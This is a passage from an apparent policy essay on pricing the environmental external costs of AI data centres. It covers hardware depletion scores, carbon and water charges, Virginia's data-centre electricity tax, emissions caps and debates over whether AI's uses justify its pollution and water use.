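(yearly extraction ÷ stock²) for that metal ÷ (yearly extraction ÷ stock²) for antimony

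If the world extracts a metal as fast as antimony but has ten times as much of it, a kilogram of it scores 0.01. If geologists then double their estimate of the metal's stock, the score falls to 0.0025, even though nothing about the mine or the product has changed.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts the resource depletion from training its Large 2 model and using it for 18 months at 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent. A reply of 400 tokens, about a page, adds 0.16 milligrams. The 660 kilograms are a weighted score, not a quantity of metal. Under Mistral's conversion factors, the 0.04 grams of gold in an A100 count about 450 times as much as its 1.4 kilograms of copper.

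Newer studies cast doubt on Mistral's total of 660 kilograms. Morand and colleagues estimate that making one A100 card accounts for about 0.006 kilograms, so Mistral's total would correspond to making about 109,000 cards. Falk and colleagues estimate that training Large 2 would use up the working lives of at most 751 cards. Mistral's total also covers other equipment and the model's use, but these probably cannot explain such a large gap. The company acknowledges that it had to approximate the effects of making the processors because nobody had published a reliable inventory.

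Later inventories still rely on rough assumptions. Almost all of an A100's score comes from the heat sink, circuit board and other parts outside the chip, and Morand and colleagues assign the A100's figure for those parts to every card. Their model therefore gives the smaller L4 card a score of 0.006 kilograms, while a study for the French environment agency ADEME gives it 0.0025. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) uses ADEME's calculator but has to assume that every card has the same casing weight and that the heat sink makes up the same share of each card's weight.

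These scores are mainly useful for comparing hardware choices, such as whether to replace cards every year or every three years. They depend very little on how much power the hardware uses. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, the depletion score stays between 8.1 and 8.3 kilograms across a wide range of assumptions about how busy the processors are and how much extra power the building needs, while the estimate of water use rises from 12 to 21 million litres.

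Antimony equivalent does not measure external cost, because it does not depend on whether the buyer paid a scarcity rent, whether anyone will miss the metal or how much the mine pollutes. Morand and colleagues estimate that a year's sales of Nvidia AI cards, to September 2024, account for 18.7 tonnes of antimony equivalent and 698,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At $190 a tonne, the emissions do about $133 million of damage. The 18.7 tonnes have no comparable price, and multiplying them by the market price of antimony would be meaningless.

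### Depletion in national accounts

Governments calculate gross domestic product (GDP) according to an international standard, the System of National Accounts. The 2008 version recorded depletion in a separate account of changes in assets, so using up a country's oil did not reduce its measured income. The 2025 version counts depletion as a cost of production, as the OECD guide explains. This does not change GDP, but it lowers net domestic product, which already subtracted the wear on machines and buildings.

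In the guide's example, a deposit yields $100 of rent a year for ten years. At a 2% discount rate, the deposit is worth $916 at the start. Depletion in the first year costs about $92, leaving about $8 of the rent as net income. A new discovery does not offset the $92, because the standard records discoveries separately. *Incorporating depletion as production cost into the national accounts* (Liu et al.) applies the method to Norway's petroleum.

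The OECD's *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources* expects statistical offices to publish growth in net domestic product alongside GDP growth. This will make it easier to check, as weak sustainability requires, whether a country is living off its resources. But the deduction for depletion appears in the accounts of the country that extracts the resource. If an American data centre uses Chilean copper, the depletion lowers Chile's net domestic product, not that of the United States.

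The deduction is also not an estimate of external cost, because statisticians value depletion at market prices. This includes the part that buyers have already paid for and leaves out climate damage. Statisticians record pollution that lowers the quality of land or water in a separate category, degradation. The 2025 standard does not address the depletion of water, so a country that drains an aquifer to cool its data centres or power plants will report the same net domestic product as if the aquifer were still full.

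## How should the external costs be priced?

A company is choosing between two electricity suppliers for a data centre. One charges 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and emits 0.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each, while the other charges 6 cents and emits 0.8 kilograms. Without a charge for emissions, the company saves 2 cents per kilowatt-hour by choosing the dirtier supply, which does 13.3 cents more climate damage if the damage is valued at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

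| Cents per kilowatt-hour | Cleaner supply | Dirtier supply |
|---|---|---|
| Price with no tax | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Price with a carbon tax of $190 a tonne | 9.9 | 21.2 |
| Price with a flat electricity tax of 5 cents | 13.0 | 11.0 |

The carbon tax adds 1.9 cents to the cleaner supply and 15.2 cents to the dirtier one, so the company switches to the cleaner supply. The flat tax adds 5 cents to both, so the dirtier supply stays 2 cents cheaper.

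A data centre on the grid can't choose which plant supplies it. Hebous and Vernon (2023) point out in *Cryptocarbon*, an International Monetary Fund study of cryptocurrency mining, that this makes it hard to tax a user's electricity according to its source. A carbon tax on the fuel avoids the problem. If the fuel for a kilowatt-hour costs 2.5 cents at a coal plant and 3 cents at a gas plant, the grid operator runs the coal plant first. A tax of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide raises the coal plant's cost to about 21.5 cents and the gas plant's to 10.6, so the gas plant runs first and nobody has to trace the power to a customer.

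A flat tax on electricity reduces emissions only by making people use less of it. That might work well for crypto miners, whose main cost is power. In Hebous and Vernon's model, a tax of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour cuts their electricity use by 45%. AI companies would probably respond much less. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $525 to the cost of running an A100 graphics card at full power for three years. If the card cost $10,000, the tax would give its owner little reason to leave it idle. Most of the possible reduction in AI's emissions therefore has to come from cleaner electricity, which a flat tax does nothing to encourage.

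A flat tax is simple to collect because large users have meters. Other proposals would tax the computing power used to train a model, or each use of a model, as Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. Those taxes would track the harm even less closely, since the same computation can run on wind power or on coal.

### The IMF's estimate for data centres

*Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (Hebous and Vernon-Lin, 2024) extends the IMF's work to data centres. It puts the right tax at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for climate damage, or 5.2 cents including air pollution, and estimates that the tax could raise up to $18 billion a year worldwide.

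Muller's more recent estimate of the damage from American data centres works out at 9.8 cents. Nearly all the difference is in the climate part:

| Cents per kilowatt-hour | IMF, world, 2024 | Muller, United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Air pollution | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 5.2 | 9.8 |

In the mining study, the IMF multiplies a carbon price by the emissions per kilowatt-hour. It uses $75 a tonne, the price that models suggest would keep the world on course for 2 °C of warming. Muller uses $190, an estimate of the damage that a tonne does. His figures imply emissions of about 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so at $75 a tonne his climate estimate would be 3.1 cents, almost the same as the IMF's.

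A government committed to the 2 °C target could reasonably use the lower price, but that price achieves the target only if every carbon emitter pays it. A corrective tax in Pigou's sense should be based on the damage.

The revenue estimate is also out of date. At 5.2 cents per kWh, $18 billion corresponds to about 350 TWh, but the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The same tax would now raise about $25 billion if companies did not cut their use.

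A single rate also doesn't reflect the large differences between places. For miners, Hebous and Vernon calculate a tax of 16.5 cents on coal power, 4.7 cents on gas power, and 2.4 cents on an equal mix of gas and renewables, all including air pollution. Charging everyone 5.2 cents would be about right for gas but would cover less than a third of the harm from coal.

### A carbon tax on data centres alone

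Most economists would prefer a carbon tax on everyone, but few American politicians will propose one. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* suggests taxing only data centres, at the global social cost of carbon. It argues that voters dislike carbon taxes because they expect to pay them, but that they also dislike data centres and would not see this tax on their bills.

The main objection to taxing only data centres is that a tonne emitted by a data centre does the same damage as a tonne emitted by a cement works. Suppose the data centre can avoid a tonne for $150 and the cement works can avoid one for $30. A $190 tax on the data centre alone leads it to spend the $150, while the cement works has no reason to spend the $30, even though $150 there would have avoided five tonnes. The narrow tax is still better than no tax, because it prevents $190 of damage for $150, but it is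 an expensive way to cut emissions.

Relocation could reverse even that gain. If a data centre using gas power that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour faces a tax of 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its owner might build the next one in a country with no such tax, where coal power emits 1 kilogram. The same computing would produce two and a half times the emissions. Slow Boring proposes penalising American companies that use untaxed data centres abroad. This could work because so much of the industry is American, though officials would need reliable emissions data from other countries. Relocation is also less of a risk for AI than for mining, because power is a smaller share of the cost.

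In the United States, tax breaks can offset a charge for pollution. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres was worth nearly $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour of the 46.4 TWh that Muller estimates the state's data centres used in 2025. If a state charged 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for pollution and kept such an exemption, the industry's total tax bill would be about the same as with neither, although the charge would still reward cleaner power if it varied with emissions.

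States grant these exemptions partly because other states do. When North Carolina's governor proposed ending his state's tax breaks, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that this would signal that the state was "closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). The warning may be right for one state acting alone, but it is much less convincing if many states act together, because developers would then gain little by moving.

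The exemptions are not necessarily mistakes. Slow Boring argues that states use them to patch badly designed tax codes and attract projects that bring in more revenue overall. But Hebous and Vernon-Lin call the net benefits "unclear at best", given the environmental damage and how few jobs the projects create.

### What extra demand does under an emissions cap

The European Union (EU) caps emissions from power plants and heavy industry by issuing a limited number of allowances, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies must hold one for every tonne they emit. They can trade allowances, which gives carbon a price.

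If emissions are capped at a fixed 100 million tonnes and a new data centre leads a gas plant to emit another million, the plant's owner has to buy a million more allowances. This raises their price until other companies find it cheaper to cut a million tonnes than to keep buying. Total emissions remain at 100 million tonnes, so the data centre has made allowances more expensive for everyone else but has done no extra climate damage.

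If a government also taxes the data centre's carbon and the data centre uses less power, the gas plant needs fewer allowances. Other companies buy the spare allowances and emit the carbon instead, which economists call the waterbed effect. Under a fixed cap, their emissions offset 100% of the reduction, as Ritz (2024) notes in *Overlapping climate policies*, so the extra tax charges for damage that the cap has already prevented.

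Real caps are less rigid. When companies hold a large surplus of allowances, the EU moves 24% of the surplus into a reserve each year, and it cancels allowances in the reserve above a limit of 400 million. If a data centre uses up a million spare allowances, the reserve takes in 240,000 fewer that year and about 560,000 fewer over three years. If the EU would otherwise have cancelled those 560,000, the data centre has raised total emissions by 560,000 tonnes, and a tax on its carbon would do some good.

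The EU is now changing these rules. In July, the European Commission proposed cutting the intake rate to 12%, which would reduce the 560,000 in this example to about 320,000 (Xinhua, *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden*, 2026). It has separately proposed to stop cancelling allowances (European Parliament, *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*). The Parliament's environment committee voted to keep cancellation but raise the limit to 650 million (MLex, *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve*, 2026). Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement by 18 November, according to the automated legislation tracker BILL (*Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, 2026). If the EU cancels fewer allowances, the cap will be closer to a fixed one, and the climate case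 for an additional tax on data centres will be weaker.

But politicians can loosen a cap when allowances become expensive. The July proposal would also slow the cap's yearly decline from 4.4% to 3.7% in 2031–2035 and to 1.7% in 2036–2040. If demand from data centres adds to the pressure for such changes, it could raise emissions despite the cap.

Some other systems have a minimum price, including California's and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which caps power plant emissions in several eastern states. When the price is at the minimum, governments hold back the allowances that nobody will buy. Demand from a new data centre then leads them to sell more allowances, and emissions rise. If an allowance costs $20 and a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, an extra charge of up to $170 a tonne would be justified. An extra charge of $190 would count $20 of the harm twice.

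*Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2025) finds that policies added to a carbon cap can either complement it or raise total emissions, depending on their design, location and timing. A carbon cap also does not control where plants emit fine particles. People downwind of a plant that runs harder to supply a data centre are still harmed, so a separate charge for air pollution remains justified.

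### When does buying clean power cancel a company's emissions?

Companies often say they match all their electricity with clean power. They may sign a long contract with a wind or solar farm, or buy certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. If a tax exempts such purchases, as Hebous and Vernon-Lin suggest it could, the rules must distinguish purchases that reduce emissions from those that only change who claims the clean power.

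A hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts all day. For 12 hours of daylight, solar power is plentiful and each extra megawatt-hour of demand adds only 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At night, coal plants meet most extra demand, and each megawatt-hour adds 0.8 tonnes. The data centre therefore adds 1,080 tonnes a day, 960 of them at night.

| What the company buys | Emissions it reports per day | Emissions it adds per day |
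|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,080 tonnes | 1,080 tonnes |
| Power from existing clean plants, matched yearly or hourly | 0 | 1,080 tonnes |
| Power from a new solar farm, matched yearly | 0 | 840 tonnes |
| Power from new clean plants, matched hourly | 0 | 0 |

With yearly matching, the company needs as much clean power over the year as it uses. A new solar farm that averages 200 megawatts during the day would supply enough, but it avoids only 240 tonnes a day because the grid is already fairly clean when the sun is out. At night, the data centre still relies on coal. Hourly matching requires clean power in every hour the data centre runs, so the company would also have to pay for batteries, wind farms or a nuclear plant.

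Yearly matching can be enough in some places. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supplied the extra power day and night, the solar farm would avoid exactly as much carbon as the data centre added. A solar farm in a region that burns coal all day could avoid even more. The important measure is how much carbon the new plant prevents. Hourly matching is mainly a safeguard for when nobody can measure that well.

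Buying clean power from existing plants usually does not reduce emissions. If a data centre contracts for all the output of an old hydroelectric dam, the dam's previous customers have to get their power elsewhere. Balkan Green Energy News' *Data centers threaten to derail Europe's energy transition* reports a warning from the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels that this could push other sectors back onto fossil fuels. A contract does help if it keeps open a clean plant that would otherwise have closed.

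Even a new plant may not add its full output to the supply of clean power. Slow Boring notes that renewable power for a new use takes up windy land, transmission lines and construction capacity that could have been used to replace fossil fuels elsewhere. If a developer would have built the same solar farm for another buyer, the data centre's contract changes only who buys the power.

These problems affect a tax on data centres much more than a tax on fuel. A coal plant pays fuel tax on what it burns at night, whatever certificates its customers hold. But if a tax on data centres exempts clean contracts, companies can avoid it by buying the output of existing dams and reactors, while total emissions stay the same.

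### Scarcity prices and discharge charges

An ideal water charge would be high during a drought and close to zero when the river is full. Most businesses pay much the same rate all year, averaging about $1.50 per 1,000 litres, which mainly covers pumping and treatment.

That is too little to change how a data centre cools its servers. In the earlier comparison, dry cooling saved 1.8 litres of water on site for every kilowatt-hour of computing but used an extra 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the operator would spend between $5.60 and $17 on electricity for every 1,000 litres saved. An operator that has both systems would therefore keep evaporating water in a drought. If a scarcity charge raised the price of water to $12 per 1,000 litres in August, an operator at the low end of that electricity range would switch to dry cooling for the month.

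Pricing only the water can lead operators to save water by increasing emissions. If gas plants supply the extra electricity for dry cooling, a carbon tax of $190 a tonne would raise the smaller cost of that electricity from $5.60 to about $9.80 per 1,000 litres of water saved. With water at $8 per 1,000 litres and no carbon tax, the operator would choose dry cooling even though the extra electricity and its emissions cost more than the water is worth. Power plants should also pay a scarcity price for water, or some of the water use will move to them.

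For polluted water, a charge per kilogram of nitrate avoids the problem with permits that limit only concentration, which a company can meet by diluting its blowdown. A company that did this would discharge more nitrate and so pay more. The rate should depend on place and season, and be highest for wastewater spread on fields in winter.

### Tradable water rights

An authority can also limit total water use and let people trade their shares. If a farmer earns 20 cents from using 1,000 litres and a data centre would have to spend $5.60 to do without them, both gain from a sale at any price in between. According to *Structuring Water Resilience for Data Center Development*, a post on the law firm blog Gravel2Gavel, a secure legal right to water has become as important as electricity in choosing a site.

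Trades in water rights can hurt people who take no part in them. Suppose a farmer takes 100 litres from a river, and the crops consume 70 while 30 flow back. If a data centre buys the right to all 100 and evaporates or pipes away every litre, users downstream lose the 30 litres that used to return and get no compensation. The water authority can prevent this by letting the farmer sell only the 70 litres that the crops consumed.

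### When a town bargains with a developer

Where no such market exists, a town can bargain directly, as Coase suggested. But if it doesn't know how much harm to expect, it may ask for too little. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Much Water Will That Data Center Need?* questions whether local officials know a project's water needs when they approve it, since the operating data is often confidential and companies have no legal duty to disclose it. Competition between towns can make this worse. Say three towns would each suffer $5 million of harm but estimate it at $3 million, $5 million and $8 million. The developer will go to the town with the lowest estimate, which may accept $4 million and lose $1 million. A contract that charges steeply for water above the amount the developer declared would help by making the developer pay for understating its needs.

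Bargaining also fails when the people who are harmed take no part in it. A town council can agree a generous payment while a neighbouring village's wells run low, or while a power plant two states away burns more coal. The payment may also never reach the households whose wells have run dry.

*Data Center Resource Consumption* reports that Tucson, Arizona, rejected a plan to sell land for a data centre, largely because of concerns about groundwater and energy prices. If the expected losses mattered more to residents than any payment the developer would have made, rejecting the project was the right outcome. If residents overestimated the losses, they and the developer missed a deal that would have benefited both.

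### Virginia taxes the kilowatt-hour

The most important new price in 2026 is the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), which charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. It covers power that a data centre generates for itself, so a company can't avoid the tax by leaving the grid and installing gas turbines.

The rate is about an eighth of Muller's damage estimate for Virginia, 9.2 cents, and is the same for every source of power. Haner concludes in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that the aim was simply to raise money from an unpopular industry, since the tax gives no advantage to solar or wind.

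The tax's cap weakens the incentive further. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. The tax reaches that limit at about 55 TWh, and beyond it the effective rate falls as electricity use and the resulting harm increase. If Virginia's data centres used 80 TWh, they would pay $880 million and get back $280 million, which lowers the effective rate to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

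The state Senate had proposed something closer to a charge for harm. According to Bloomberg Law, data centres would have paid $35 to $45 for each kilowatt of diesel generating capacity, depending partly on emission standards, which would have raised $582 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The fee would have given data centres a reason to install cleaner generators but not to run them less. It was also probably too high, since Han and colleagues' figures imply that Virginia's generators do roughly $150 million to $210 million of health damage a year when they emit 7% of what their permits allow.

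Virginia's data centres will also pay for carbon from early 2027, when the state's participation in RGGI will add about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Assembly To Data Centers*, a Bacon's Rebellion commentary critical of the new taxes. Households will get a rebate, but large users will pay in full. The two charges total 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only the RGGI charge gives power plants a reason to emit less.

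Virginia politicians are still arguing about who should get the tax revenue, which has gone towards health care. A Republican bill would give the money to households through their utility bills, but Senate leaders think the bill is unlikely to pass, according to Beyer (2026), in *Cornett says he'll introduce a bill to pass proceeds…*. Who gets the revenue is a question of fairness and doesn't change a data centre's incentive to save power or buy it from a cleaner source.

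### Other proposals to charge data centres

In August, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee, proposed taxing data centres' revenue at a "low single-digit rate". The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) cites energy prices and strained water supplies, but the tax would not vary with either. A data centre that runs on wind power would pay as much as one that runs on coal. The largest operators could even owe more tax if they paid more for clean electricity, because to prevent avoidance the proposal sets a minimum taxable revenue based on costs, including electricity, plus a profit margin.

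Wyden's stated purpose is to raise money for workers and communities that AI harms. Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, object that a tax on AI can change behaviour or raise a lot of revenue, but not both. This is a serious problem for a tax meant to fund retraining for decades, but not for a corrective tax, whose revenue should fall as companies stop causing the harm.

Wyden would also deny new data centres some existing federal tax breaks, including the right to deduct the whole cost of equipment immediately. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, finds that experts across the political spectrum tend to favour neutrality, meaning the tax code should treat different investments alike. Ending a tax break would fit that principle only if it ended for everyone, not just for data centres.

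| Measure | Method | Tied to the harm? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax | Price | No, same for all power | In force until July 2028 |
| RGGI in Virginia | Cap with a price | Yes, for carbon | Due in early 2027 |
| Wyden's tax | Price | No, based on revenue | Proposed |
| Ontario power rate | Price | Covers grid costs, not pollution | Proposed |
| New York pause on large sites | Moratorium | Only through size | In force for up to a year |
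| National pause | Moratorium | No | Proposed |

Under Ontario's proposed large-user tariff, data centres, including those already built, would pay in full for their power and for the equipment that delivers it (Kervin, 2026, *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres*). In Washington, lawmakers are considering new costs and restrictions for data centres together with faster construction of energy infrastructure (Harder, 2026, *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*). In November, Congress was debating a permitting overhaul that could charge data centres billions of dollars (SEJ, 2026, *Congress Looks to Charge Data Centers Billions in Sweeping Energy Plan*).

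### Standards and moratoria

A standard sets what equipment a company must use or how much it may emit. It can work as well as a price in some cases, such as the gas turbines at Southaven. Qiang and colleagues' main estimates imply that each kilogram of nitrogen oxides from the turbines does roughly $26 of health damage. If the owner had to pay that wherever a turbine ran, the owner would compare the cost of a catalyst with the savings over the turbine's whole life, and short permits would no longer matter. Requiring a catalyst on every such turbine would achieve nearly the same result and be easier to enforce. The requirement would be wasteful only for turbines that seldom run, such as those kept for emergencies.

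A moratorium stops construction altogether. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose one, blocking new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It will last up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Fourteen state legislatures have considered bills to restrict data centres, and Maine came close to a statewide moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national one (Becker, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026).

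A moratorium blocks new data centres even when their benefits far exceed their harm. In the riverside factory example, it would prevent the $13 unit along with the $10 one. It also does nothing about data centres already running, however dirty their power, and a threshold of 50 megawatts gives developers a reason to build at 49. Like a tax in a single state, it may send projects to places with dirtier grids.

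The case for a limit is stronger where harm rises suddenly. One more tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage as the tonne before it, so a price works well even if regulators can't predict how companies will respond. But on an electricity grid, another 100 megawatts may do no harm while there is spare capacity and cause blackouts once that runs out. A price set slightly too low could let demand pass that point. New York had more than 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting to connect.

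A state whose grid can safely take another 2 gigawatts could limit demand without a ban by auctioning that capacity to the projects willing to pay most for it. A short pause can also be worthwhile if officials use it to find out how much capacity the grid has, because a data centre built in the wrong place will be there for decades. New York's wider plan includes reconsidering tax incentives for large developers and making them contribute to grid upgrades.

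## Does it matter what the AI is used for?

Two customers each give an AI agent a task that uses 100 watt-hours of electricity. A lawyer wants a second check of a contract, and a father wants a story about two ducks. At the average emission rate that Muller's national figures imply, each task adds about 42 grams of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide does the same damage in both cases, even though the story may seem a worse reason to pollute.

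### The case for neutrality

Suppose an AI company charges 10 cents to write a story for a father or to check a contract for a lawyer, and a corrective tax adds 1 cent for the pollution from either task. The father would pay 50 cents for the story, so he still buys it. The lawyer has already read the contract and would pay only 10.5 cents for another check, so she skips it. The tax prevents the task that is worth less than its full cost, without an official having to decide which use matters more.

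The argument for neutrality about uses is that when users pay for all the harm they cause, they keep only the uses that are worth more to them than the total cost to everyone. There is then no further environmental reason to object to a use because of its purpose. Officials who ranked uses would make mistakes, because they can't see how much a task is worth to the person who asks for it.

The charge for a short chatbot prompt would be tiny. At Muller's average of about 10 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, roughly 42,000 of Google's median text prompts would do $1 of damage.

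| Use | Electricity | Damage at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.0024 cents |
| Typical image | 2.9 Wh | 0.03 cents |
| Agent task with reasoning | 100 Wh | 1 cent |
| Long, high-resolution video clip | More than 400 Wh | More than 4 cents |

The figure for a prompt leaves out training, which might add between a sixth and a half, and because it is a median, it doesn't reflect the few prompts that use far more. It also omits water. If a prompt takes 2 millilitres, including water at power plants, and water is worth $12 per 1,000 litres in a drought, that adds another 0.0024 cents. Counting chip manufacturing and the added risk of blackouts would raise the figure further, but valuing carbon at $50 a tonne instead of $190 would cut the pollution damage to about 0.001 cents. Few users would notice a charge of even several times 0.0024 cents.

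Neutrality applies only to harm from the electricity, water and equipment. A fraudster who has an AI agent write scam letters would harm the victims just as much if the data centre ran on solar power. The remedy is to prosecute the fraud rather than charge fraudsters a higher carbon tax. Other uses benefit outsiders. Masley cites leak-detection software that saved 3 billion gallons (11 billion litres) of water in New Jersey over a few years, though he notes that it isn't the kind of generative AI behind chatbots. A government that wants more leak detection can subsidise it and still charge for the electricity it uses.

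A more difficult objection is that willingness to pay depends on income, so a rich person using AI on a whim can outbid a poor student who needs it for homework. That is a good reason to give the student money or free access to a chatbot, but a weaker reason to waive the pollution charge, since the people downwind of the power plant may be poorer than the student.

### When nobody charges for the harm

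The argument for neutrality depends on users paying for the harm, and in most places they don't. Even Virginia's new electricity tax is only about an eighth of the estimated damage. Without the 1-cent tax in the example, the lawyer pays 10 cents for a check that is worth 10.5 cents to her and does 1 cent of damage, which leaves society half a cent worse off. The value of a use then matters again, because people continue some low-value uses that a correct price would end.

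But a correct price would end only uses that are barely worth their present cost. Charging for the damage would add about 9% to the cost of buying a $10,000 A100 graphics card and running it at full power for three years, so a use should stop if it is worth less than about 109% of what it costs now. A ban on frivolous uses would miss serious uses that should stop, like the lawyer's second check, and would end many frivolous ones that people value far above their full cost.

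AI gets more low-value use when it is free. People who pay nothing for a chatbot will use it even when the answer is worth little to them, and AI summaries appear above search results whether or not the reader wants them. Ritchie's best guess is that much of AI's electricity goes to uses that people haven't asked for. The company still pays for the electricity, so a pollution charge would give it a reason to drop features that few people value. Until such a charge exists, letting readers turn the summaries off would end some of the least valuable uses.

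### The Water Waster 3000

In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) argues that using water can be wasteful no matter how little is used. He imagines a product, the Water Waster 3000, that uses drinking water every day to spin a wheel. The wheel drives nothing, and its only tangible benefit is that some people enjoy watching it. Boyd thinks we would call the machine a waste of water whether it used one gallon a day or a thousand, and that we could not defend it by pointing out that other entertainments use more.

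Boyd is responding to comparisons like Masley's, in which making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million chatbot prompts, and a sheet of paper takes as much as 2,550. Such figures suggest that people who buy jeans and complain about AI's water use are hypocrites. He argues that people need clothes, so making them does not waste water. He admits that many people buy more clothes than they need, and that golf is arguably frivolous. But someone who has just bought jeans can still criticise a neighbour for leaving a tap running.

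Masley had already answered people who say AI's water use is worse than the water used to make jeans because AI has no value. They seem to judge an activity by its value divided by its water use, so anything useless ranks below anything useful, however little water it uses. He compares an enjoyable activity that costs $40,000 with a useless one that costs a cent. Anyone trying to save money should look for a cheaper way to do the first, even though the second is a complete waste. Similarly, driving to a place you want to visit does more environmental harm than cycling in the wrong direction.

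His other example is a cook with a 10-litre pot of water. The cook could remove 2 millilitres with a dropper, about as much as a prompt uses if the power plant's water is counted, and still make the same meal. It would be absurd to spend time saving those 2 millilitres, even though they are "wasted".

Boyd is right that a small quantity is no evidence that the use is worthwhile. The comparison with jeans shows how little water a prompt takes, but not whether the prompt is worth that water. Masley himself accepts that if AI is entirely valueless, all the water it uses is wasted. Accusing critics of hypocrisy doesn't help his argument either, because their own waste doesn't make anyone else's use of resources worthwhile.

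But the thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because people enjoy watching the wheel, as they would a fountain. If the owner pays what the water is worth to everyone else, the neighbours have no uncompensated loss, even if they think the wheel is silly. A worthwhile use can also impose an external cost. A hospital that dries up a neighbour's well owes the neighbour a new one, even if the hospital does excellent work.

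Boyd suggests that critics and enthusiasts disagree about whether AI's "value-per-milliliter" is high enough, though he thinks disputes over water use make that ratio practically impossible to calculate. A millilitre is also the wrong unit, because the harm from taking one varies so much from place to place. Dividing the value by the harm instead would give the ordinary test of whether a use is worth more than the harm it does.

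Masley is right that individuals needn't worry about the pollution from their prompts. Someone who sends 10,000 useless prompts a year causes about 24 cents of pollution damage. If their time is worth $20 an hour, a second spent deciding whether to send a prompt costs more than 200 times as much as the damage from sending it. Running 24 long agent tasks a day would cause far more damage, almost $90 a year.

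His argument is weaker as a guide to policy. A legislature makes rules for all prompts, videos and agents at once, and the electricity they use does perhaps $8 billion to $9 billion of damage a year in the United States. If AI had no value, that damage would be a large waste, even though almost every user's share of it was trivial.

Masley also objects to mentioning water when the use itself is harmful. If an authoritarian government uses AI to spy on people, adding that each query evaporates a few drops of water trivialises the complaint. He writes that making a gun takes at least 10,000 times as much water as a prompt uses in a data centre, but nobody facing armed authoritarians would bring that up. The purpose of the surveillance matters a great deal, but it doesn't change the value of the water.

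### Comparing the damage with the economic gains

Muller roughly compares his $3.7 billion estimate of the yearly damage from AI's electricity with what AI might add to American GDP. The table also shows the comparison using the higher damage figure that newer data suggest.

| If AI raises GDP by | Implied gain per year | Damage as a share of the gain, Muller | The same, with damage of $8 billion to $9 billion |
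|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $31 billion | 12% | 26% to 29% |
| 0.5% | $154 billion | 2.4% | 5% to 6% |
| 1% | $308 billion | about 1% | about 3% |

Muller concludes that the damage appears very small compared with the possible benefits unless AI's effect on GDP is tiny. This holds even at the higher figure of $9 billion, which would exceed the gain only if AI added less than about 0.03% to GDP.

However, the gains in GDP are assumptions. Muller compares them with damage from 2025 but judges them against forecasts for 2030, when AI will probably use much more electricity. The damage figure also leaves out water. GDP is an imperfect measure of benefit too, because it includes spending on new data centres whether or not they prove useful and leaves out most of the value of free services.

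Masley argues that AI's resource use and its economic value will tend to rise together, because companies won't be able to afford a huge expansion if AI adds little to the economy. On his view, the highest forecasts of water use will come true only if AI is worth a lot. This is plausible over a decade, but investors can fund an unprofitable business for years. Even a profitable business doesn't have to cover the costs it imposes on its neighbours.

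Some uses of AI may not be worthwhile even if its total benefits exceed its total damage. If AI speeds up drug research and programming, for example, those gains could far outweigh the damage from all its uses, including billions of unread search summaries that do more harm than good.

A favourable total doesn't compensate the people who are harmed. Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If AI adds 0.5% to GDP, it passes easily, but the test doesn't require the winners to pay anything. At Muller's average rates, the electricity behind the higher damage estimate causes roughly 150 to 170 early deaths a year through air pollution. He finds this kind of damage is greatest in large cities. Houston, Dallas and San Antonio each bear more than $10 million of it a year from data centres of all kinds, and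 some of the people who breathe that air never use AI.

The comparison is therefore a good argument against banning AI, but not against charging for the harm. If the damage is only a few percent of the gains, the companies and their customers could pay for all of it and still keep nearly everything they gained.

### Is disapproval an external cost?

A woman in Ohio might be so upset that strangers use a chatbot to write wedding speeches that she would pay $5 a year to stop it, even though the data centre is far away, runs on solar power and uses no water. She has no part in the transaction and the chatbot's price doesn't include her distress, so her distress meets the literal definition of an external cost.

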